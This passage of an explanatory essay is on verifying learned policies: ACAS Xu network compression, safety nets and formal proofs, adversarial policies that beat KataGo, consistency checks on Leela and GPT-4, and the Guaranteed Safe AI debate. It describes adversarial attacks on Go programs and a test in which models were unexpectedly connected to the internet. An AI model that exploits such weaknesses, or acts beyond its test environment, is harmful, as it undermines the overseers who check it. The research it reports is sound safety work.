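| Intruder's position | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
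|---|---|---|---|
| Grid point slightly to the left | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Grid point slightly to the right | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Halfway between, by averaging | 5 | 6 | 5 |

At both grid points, going straight is only second best, because the aircraft would pass uncomfortably close. Halfway between them, the intruder is directly ahead and going straight is the worst choice, yet it ranks highest when the two grid points' scores are averaged. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out the general problem that interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any surrounding grid point.

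Even checking every entry in the table would not cover all the advice the system can give, because aircraft, unlike the positions in a chess tablebase, can be in situations that fall between entries.

### A network that did better than its table

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the turn table. Dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly cuts this by a factor of 180, to just over two gigabytes (120 million states with five scores each). That is still too much for many aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 megabytes as the memory of a current flight management computer.

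Julian and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the table further. One, which they call origami compression, merges parts of the table that are nearly identical or mirror images of each other. The other replaces the table with a neural network of about 600,000 weights, which takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

A network trained to minimise its average error in reproducing the scores kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. In many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent by increasing the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better.

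They tested the original table and all the compressed versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighted by how likely each encounter was:

| Version | Size | States with a different best advisory | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% |
| Origami, closest copy | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% |
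| Origami, looser copy | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% |
| Origami, loosest copy | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% |

The network had 18 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it was trained to copy. It also raised fewer alerts and reversed the direction of its advice less often.

In chess, a player can match a correct tablebase but cannot get a better result than the table's value against perfect play. The scores in the collision-avoidance table are approximate even for the assumed model, because of the grid, and the model is itself an approximation, so a network can do better than the table. Julian and colleagues think theirs did because it replaces the table's blocky regions with smooth ones, and so sometimes gives an alert earlier. In one simulated encounter, the network turned the drone left soon enough to pass in front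 of the intruder. With the table, the same turn came later, the system then changed direction, and the aircraft nearly collided.

Agreement with the table is therefore a poor measure of safety. The looser origami copy differed from the original far more often than the closest copy did, yet had 16 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions. It also issued many more alerts. An auditor who ranked the versions by agreement would put the network behind the closest copy, even though the network did better in the simulations.

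The simulations also have limits. Julian and colleagues chose encounters that concentrate on near misses, and they caution that the reduction in alerts might not hold in a broader set. The simulated aircraft follow a statistical model of air traffic, so the test compares the policies within that model rather than in real traffic. A policy that does better on average can also still give terrible advice in particular states.

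In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables*, Boniol and colleagues compared five of the publicly available ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table lists "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it lists a turn. An overall average would hide this difference. If 95 per cent of states needed no action, a network that was right in 98 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest would score 96 per cent overall. These networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they may have learned from a different version of the table, which could account for part of the disagreement.

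*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes learning a better policy from the original problem instead of copying the table. This would include encounters with several aircraft, since the original policy considers only one intruder. The approach would remove the table's limits, but also the only complete reference for checking the network.

### Keeping the table where the network differs

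A more cautious response is to keep the network and correct it wherever it departs from the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid that does this in five steps:

1. Divide the range of possible states into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table.
2. For each box, work out which advisories the table can give there.
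3. Try to prove that the network can't give any other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. Store the table's entries for every box where the proof fails. These entries form the "safety net".
5. In flight, check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

This resembles the list of exceptions that corrects a game-playing network, but a box contains infinitely many states, so they can't be compared one by one. Damour and colleagues used DeepPoly, a program that quickly computes outer limits on a network's outputs. A box passes if those limits rule out a wrong advisory. They gave the undecided boxes to slower programs that can settle the question exactly, which took two to three days.

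The proof covers only part of the problem. Damour and colleagues assumed that the aircraft had no vertical separation left and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which reduced the problem to 304,000 boxes. With variable speeds there would be about 36.8 billion. The proof doesn't establish that the network and the table agree at other speeds, though they argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case.

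The test is also weaker where the advice changes. If the table advises a left turn at one corner of a box and a right turn at another, the test accepts either turn from the network anywhere in the box. This does not affect the 87 per cent of boxes where the table gives only one advisory. The rest lie on the boundaries between advisories.

The published sizes of this hybrid are hard to reconcile. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 megabytes for the networks in one version and 162 kilobytes for the safety net. But a network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,305 weights, which take up 53 kilobytes. The 45 networks of the usual design therefore need about 2.4 megabytes. Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, later reported a reduction from four gigabytes to three megabytes, which fits this calculation.

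Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published the first open-source safety nets in August 2026. They used two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where a network was wrong, instead of proving anything about boxes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
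| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals, 4.76 mebibytes for HCAS and 222.83 for VCAS, with four gibibytes for the ACAS X table, which belongs to a much larger system. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million, so a plain list of the best advisory at each point, at one byte per point, would take 2.1 and 34.8 mebibytes. The network therefore saves no space for these two systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would bring the VCAS total down to about 20 mebibytes, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain VCAS list to 17.4. A safety net might still save space at full scale, where they expect over a billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, but nobody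 has shown this yet.

Boniol and colleagues shrank the full tables without a network by encoding the best advisory at every grid point as a binary decision diagram, the structure Hurd used for chess. Each of the five tables went from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with no errors. The tables compress well because collision avoidance is a problem of geometry, and large neighbouring regions share the same advice. Chess positions compress badly this way. Boniol and colleagues also numbered the grid values so that neighbours differ in only one bit, which lets the diagram merge more of its parts. For one table, letting the software reorder the bits cut the diagram further, from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. On a desktop computer, an average lookup took 0.45 microseconds, compared with 1.58 for the network.

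Part of the saving comes from discarding the scores. Without them, the diagrams can't handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder before choosing an advisory. They also can't compute the weighted average over uncertain states. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitations because they store only the best advisory.

### What regulators would be approving

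Existing aviation software standards assume that engineers write down requirements and then build a program to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains why these standards are insufficient for systems that engineers develop from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing guidance for such systems. The current version dates from 2024, and EASA put a proposed revision out for consultation in 2026.

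Christensen and colleagues are the first to match safety nets systematically with the objectives in this guidance. One objective is to limit how much worse a network may perform on inputs that were not in its training data. For large networks, the theoretical statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. A safety net avoids this problem because its builders check every grid point and correct every error, leaving no errors on the grid. Another objective is verification against the requirements. Here the table is the requirement, and the same sweep checks all of it. By this argument, even a very inaccurate network would meet these objectives, with a longer list of exceptions.

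The system of Christensen and colleagues rounds every real state to the nearest grid point before consulting either the network or the exceptions, so the guarantee of perfect agreement applies to the rounded states. They note that the original HCAS and VCAS tables interpolate between grid points instead, so their system can still differ from the original in flight. The boxes of Damour and colleagues cover the space between grid points, but only at the speeds they fixed.

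A second line of work concerns the standard that the industry groups EUROCAE and SAE are preparing for machine learning in aviation. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies assurance cases, structured arguments that connect each safety claim to its evidence, to the ACAS Xu hybrid. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those are the right requirements. Agreement with the table counts as verification, and Damour and colleagues recognised that it might not satisfy a regulator, even though the authorities had accepted the tables as part of a standard. They therefore added simulations comparing how the hybrid and the original table behave in flight.

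### Working backwards from a collision

Comparison with the table checks one advisory at a time, but whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole series of advisories and on how they both move. A closed-loop test covers that full sequence.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran such a test on the 45 networks. Their method closely resembles recomputing a chess endgame with the policy fixed. They started from all states where the aircraft are already too close and stepped back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states where the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. If they reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active, they had found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near mid-air collision.

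To make the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state before giving it to the network. They began with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, which divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. When they found a collision in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks and exact inputs. If the collision disappeared, they made the steps smaller and tried again.

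The test conditions favored the networks. The sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed each advisory immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. The search still found collisions within a minute, and these collisions also occurred with the original networks.

In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is flying too slowly to get out of the way. The system treats every state beyond its range as harmless, although some already lead to a collision. The chess equivalent is a class of positions that isn't closed. In another case, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving clear of its path, and the network turns the drone back into danger.

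A third collision, 159 seconds into an encounter, seems to come from how the inputs represent angles. Just before the collision, the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers, and its advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump in the input also makes HCAS harder for networks to learn, and suggest giving them the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

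Bak and Tran also ran random simulations, which can miss rare failures just as a chess player's win rate can. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters produced 17 near mid-air collisions on average. With the vertical separation shrinking over time, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would contain none. Even 150 million simulations at the same altitude produced no collision with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

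The backward search can also prove safety. With the drone's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no possible collision. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, so anyone relying on it would have to fly that version. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found collisions again.

Bak and Tran never ran the same search on the table, so their results don't show that compression caused the collisions, despite the paper's title. The table would probably share the first fault, since the networks learned from it and have the same range. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table had more near mid-air collisions than the network. A hybrid that reproduces the table perfectly would also reproduce any collisions the table causes.

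### Errors in the table's own advice

Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team to test a table directly. They studied version 13 of ACAS Xa, which gives only vertical advice. They could not simulate every possible future from every entry, so they first worked out the conditions under which an advisory is certain to prevent a collision.

Suppose the system tells a pilot to climb at a rate of at least c. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v and the pilot accelerates upwards at a, then after t seconds the aircraft has gained at least

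vt + at²/2

until it reaches the rate c, and at least ct more over any further t seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this lowest possible path.

For example, if an aircraft in level flight must climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder at the same altitude is approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is certain to work only if the pilot begins the climb when the aircraft are more than about 6,100 feet apart.

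Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions for all the vertical advisories except one meant for encounters with several intruders. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Other versions of the conditions allow for a pilot who reacts late and may first move in the wrong direction. With these conditions, a checker can do a little arithmetic on the current state instead of examining an endless range of futures, much as the distances in a chess table let a checker avoid searching ahead.

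They then compared the conditions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and another available advisory passed. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, 2.3 per cent of points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no advisory passes, which, like lost positions in chess, provide no evidence about the quality of the advice.

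In one counterexample, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away horizontally is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot did anything, the airliner would be about 1,000 feet above the intruder by the time they met. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the airliner's pilot levels off and gets no further advice, the intruder comes within 67 feet of the airliner's altitude as they meet. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

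Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice every second. It often starts with a mild advisory, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore accepted any advisory that a later one could still correct. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14 per cent of the grid points, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would react.

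These remaining cases are points of no return. In one of them, two aircraft are descending 1,500 feet apart and slowly getting closer, with 300 feet between their altitudes. The table's advisory is to keep descending. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest advisory is for only 2,500, so no later correction is certain to prevent the near mid-air collision. An initial advisory to climb would have left a safe option.

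A counterexample does not prove that there is a dangerous fault. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, and the comparison leaves out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance when the ground is near. The proof also assumes that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that such restrictions limit what earlier analyses can guarantee in real encounters. The comparison does not cover interpolated advice either, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

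Boniol and colleagues found similar conflicts in the ACAS Xu tables. They checked ten properties that earlier researchers had formulated for the networks. One requires the system to order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and it holds in all five tables. Four of the others fail in at least one table. Earlier researchers had proved some of these properties for a few of the networks, so in those cases a network may satisfy a rule that its own table breaks. The rule could also be too strict, since the researchers who wrote it may not have considered the whole range of states. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the rule should count as the ground truth.

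In chess, if a table and a proof disagree, at least one of them contains an error about the rules. In collision avoidance, both can be correct because they use different standards. The ACAS X table minimises expected penalties, including one for bothering the pilot, while the proved conditions require guaranteed safety in a narrower set of encounters.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the ACAS X developers three ways to combine the table with the proved safe regions. The dynamic programming that produces the table could include a prohibitive penalty for advisories outside those regions. ACAS X could add such a penalty in flight, along with its existing adjustments. Or a separate component could check the final advisory and replace it if it fails the check. This last option resembles the override used in chess programs, except that here the table's advice is what gets corrected. It gives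 the strongest guarantee, but only while the intruder flies as the proof assumes.

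## States and actions the table does not contain

A table leaves out most of the states in a full game and every action that isn't a move. Complete chess tables cover positions with at most seven pieces, so most of the moves in a game usually fall outside them. An auditor who has checked the player against every entry still needs some other reason to trust it outside the table.

### Why a perfect audit doesn't carry over

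If a player that passes every test in a table were changed to make the worst legal move in every position outside the table, but the same moves as before inside it, it would still get a perfect score. The audit therefore can't establish with certainty how a player moves in positions outside the table.

Perfect play inside the table also can't repair earlier mistakes. If a player trades pieces into a lost seven-piece ending, every move it makes from then on passes the value test, but the player can still lose the game.

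The table contains only positions with few pieces, which are not a random sample of chess, so even a perfect audit may not be good evidence about other positions. The partial eight-piece tables include only positions with an opposing pair of pawns. Difficulty can change quickly as pieces are added. Without search, the strong Leela network in Haque's audits made errors about eight times as often in a five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones. Training that improves play in small endings probably improves it in larger ones, but an auditor can't measure by how much without checking play in the larger ones.

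Garrido Merchán's Connect Four network for the full board was much weaker than the one for a small board. The small-board network played perfectly, partly because it included exceptions copied from a complete solution, each of which applies to only one position. The full-board network had no exceptions. It followed three tactical rules and preferred the centre column, but had no rule for forks, moves that create two threats at once. It nearly always beat random play but lost all 800 games against a search that looked four turns ahead. The same approach to full-sized Othello won about 87 per cent of games against random play and lost all 800 against a search that looked three turns ahead.

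The comparison shows that a method that produces perfect play with a table's help can produce very weak play without it. It doesn't show one player failing to generalise, because these are separate networks. Anyone with Böck's complete table of standard Connect Four could now find the moves that lost those games.

A single network can also break down when the board grows. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions of the Go program, reports that the official networks start to behave nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide (the standard board is 19). A volunteer retrained one network for months on larger boards, and the new version beats the official ones almost every time at those sizes.

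### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

With an unusual board size, the user at least knows that the positions are unfamiliar to the network. On the standard board, an opponent can lead a very strong program into positions it badly misjudges, with no such sign to the user.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so its training did not reward general skill at Go.

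The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary was still ahead under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule, similar to the overrides in chess programs, that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The rule ended that attack without making KataGo noticeably weaker.

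They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched KataGo with ten million visits per move, the adversary won 72 per cent of games.

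Amateurs can beat this adversary, although it beats a program that beats professionals. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several Go programs. A player's rank among ordinary opponents therefore doesn't limit how badly it can do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the training games from positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

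Each defended program resisted the original adversary well, though not always perfectly. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each one:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
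| Nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 visits. But training the adversary had taken less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. The result for the transformer makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its misjudgement of rings.

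The adversary in the first row used a new tactic. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, yet KataGo still makes this mistake. The rule hardly ever affects the best move in ordinary games, which may be why training didn't teach the network to account for it.

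A later design combines the two kinds of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested it on 24 games by the ring adversary and found that it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent. However, those games were a fixed set, and the earlier defences also handled fixed attacks well. According to KataGo's page, training to fix blind spots was still going on through 2025.

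Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can settle the matter with a table. Husna and Müller's exact solver covers late positions that split into separate regions, but auditing those positions would not have revealed the problem with rings.

### What forward search can prove

A search can settle a single position without a table. To prove that White wins, it must find one good move wherever White is to move and cover every legal move wherever Black is to move, until every line ends in a win. A learned network can pick which moves to try first. A bad pick slows the search but can't make the proof wrong, because the search still has to follow every Black reply to the end.

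Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, applied this to problems in which one player tries to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. On a full board the attacker has hundreds of legal moves, nearly all of them irrelevant. The solver finds out which ones matter as it goes:

1. It stops a line of play when some of the stones are safe even if the attacker could make any number of moves in a row.
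2. It records the region of the board that this safety depends on.
3. It treats every attacking move outside the region as a pass, so one answer deals with all of them.
4. It combines the regions from the different lines to get the region for the position before them.

The finished proof holds for every board that looks the same inside the final region, so one proof can cover an enormous number of positions that a tablebase would have to list separately.

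Shih and colleagues tested solvers on 106 problems from a book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. Their best solver proved 83 of them within five minutes each, while an older method had proved 11. It did not determine whether the other 23 were won or lost.

The solvers' answers differed from the book's in two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues examined closely. In one, the book lists a single correct first move, and the solvers found a second that also works. In the other, one solver saved the stones with a move that the book marks as a failure because it keeps less territory. That solver tested only whether the stones could be saved, so its proof and the book's verdict can both be right.

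In another problem, the network gave a slow move a probability of 0.24 and a better move 0.13. One version of the solver ran about 300,000 simulations on the slow move before completing its proof with the better one. A player that chose the move with the highest network probability would have played the slow move.

Proving the value of a position isn't enough to judge how a player handles it. To show that the player threw away a win, an auditor needs one proof that the position was won and another that the opponent can avoid losing after the player's move. To show that the player wins from the position against any defence, the auditor has to repeat the search with the player's own moves fixed, as in a full recomputation but from a single starting position.

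### Statistical bounds

Where a proof would take too long, an auditor can still count results. If a player fails in none of n independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate under the same conditions is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Three thousand games without a loss put the rate of losing below about 0.1 per cent. A bound of one in a million would take about three million games. Small samples give much looser bounds. In Garrido Merchán's study, a Connect Four network written by Grok 4.7 lost all 80 games against a four-turn search, but by the formula he used, its true chance of winning could still be as high as 4.6 per cent.

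Such a bound requires independent trials. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position play the same game every time, so 800 games between them from one starting position provide no more information than one game.

The bound also applies only to the opponents, starting positions and settings in the trials. The full-board Connect Four network's win rate against random play was accurate, but it did not predict the network's results against a search. For the same reason, a long winning record against people and ordinary programs does not bound KataGo's results against an adversary that chooses which positions arise.

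And without a table, an auditor can usually count only lost games, not bad moves.

### Consistency tests

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a program's answers aren't related in that way, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

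The tests gave Leela Chess Zero 400 search nodes per position. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A board without pawns or castling rights should get the same rating after a rotation or reflection, and any position should get the same rating if the two sides trade places. A forced move shouldn't change the rating, because the player had no choice. A move that Leela recommends shouldn't change it either, apart from small changes as the game gets closer to its end.

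| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| The only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences are rare, but some are glaring. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero because White could now give mate.

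Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. With 1,600 nodes, random positions produced rating differences above 0.5 in 0.05 per cent of cases. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the difference raised this to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent.

If Leela rates a position and its reflection differently, it hasn't necessarily chosen a bad move. It could rate a won position at 0.4 and its reflection at 0.9 and still choose a winning move in both.

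Passing these tests proves even less, because a program that rated every chess position at zero would pass all four and be useless. The false wins in the seven-position game also satisfied every value equation. Distances to checkmate exposed those false wins, but consistency tests have no comparable check.

Consistency checks also work where no table could exist, such as in forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for probabilities of future events. In 10.9 per cent of cases, its probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Prompting it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 per cent. But its failure rate rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on reworded questions, and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent on a test of conditional probabilities. Training or prompting a model to pass one test may therefore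 leave it no more consistent in general.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

A table grades only moves, so an auditor can't use it to judge an agent that can also act on the computer running the game. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

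Some researchers want to extend guarantees to open settings by building a complete description of what can happen, which the rules already provide in chess. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system and its surroundings can change. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the rook endgame, the rules of chess are the world model, "never give away a win" could be the specification, and a program that checks all 175,168 positions is the verifier.

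The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. When it can't be exact, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include too much rather than too little. A model of air traffic might, for example, allow the intruder to turn more sharply than any real aircraft can. Advice safe against all those turns is also safe against the real ones. But if the model allows too much, no advice will pass. If the intruder could appear anywhere at any moment, every flight path would be unsafe.

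Many critics of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that it can work in closed, well-understood domains, but doubt that anyone can find a world model for an open setting that is both broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as two main critiques.

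In the discussion of that defence, one critic asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if AI were used only for tasks that allow a proof. These objections are hard to meet because a conversation has no list of legal moves, and people don't agree on where persuasion becomes manipulation.

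Dickson had also described supporters as promising to prove a zero failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't require this, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That answers the charge of promising certainty, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. The collision-avoidance tables also use probabilities, and their results are only as good as the model of how aircraft fly.

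Monitoring a running system seems useful even when its developers have a guarantee, though another objection in the same discussion was that it would then be pointless. The guarantee holds only while the world model fits, and monitoring can show when it stops fitting. A chess program does something similar when it checks that a position is in the table before relying on an override.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more generally that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case of rule-following behaviour once the cases become complex enough. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. But developers don't need to certify every safe system. They can reject those they can't verify and build simpler ones, like the seven-rule strategy for the rook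 endgame, which was simple enough to prove. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge similarly answered an earlier impossibility argument by pointing out that such a result does not rule out practical work on safety.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but calls the world models this requires "challenging to construct". It also suggests turning some of what a trained network has learned into verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that captures how they recognise their own mother.

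*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. Measuring the error between the two would help the agent detect and correct departures from its specification.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) instead uses ordinary programs as world models. If a program reproduces the declared rules exactly, planning with it adds no error, so any remaining error comes from the specification or from perception. For example, a chess robot with a perfect table can still lose if its camera mistakes a bishop for a pawn.

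Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and reaches the related conclusion that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, the execution of an action or later updates. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a proof only for effects that pass through a defined set of actions and leaves properties such as truthfulness to other methods.

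The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the proposal since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple led at first. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in business and in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 the agency moved away from the machine-learning work it had planned for the programme and expanded the work on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

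In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that one reason for the new focus was speed, since AI may change society sooner than expected and information technology produces results faster than other fields. An earlier American defence programme had also shown that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure, and AI could make verification faster and cheaper. A commenter who thought most of the original proposal impractical in the near term still saw promise in software security. Software is closer to chess than human psychology is, because people write the rules that a program follows. However, a proof about a program still assumes that the hardware works as described.
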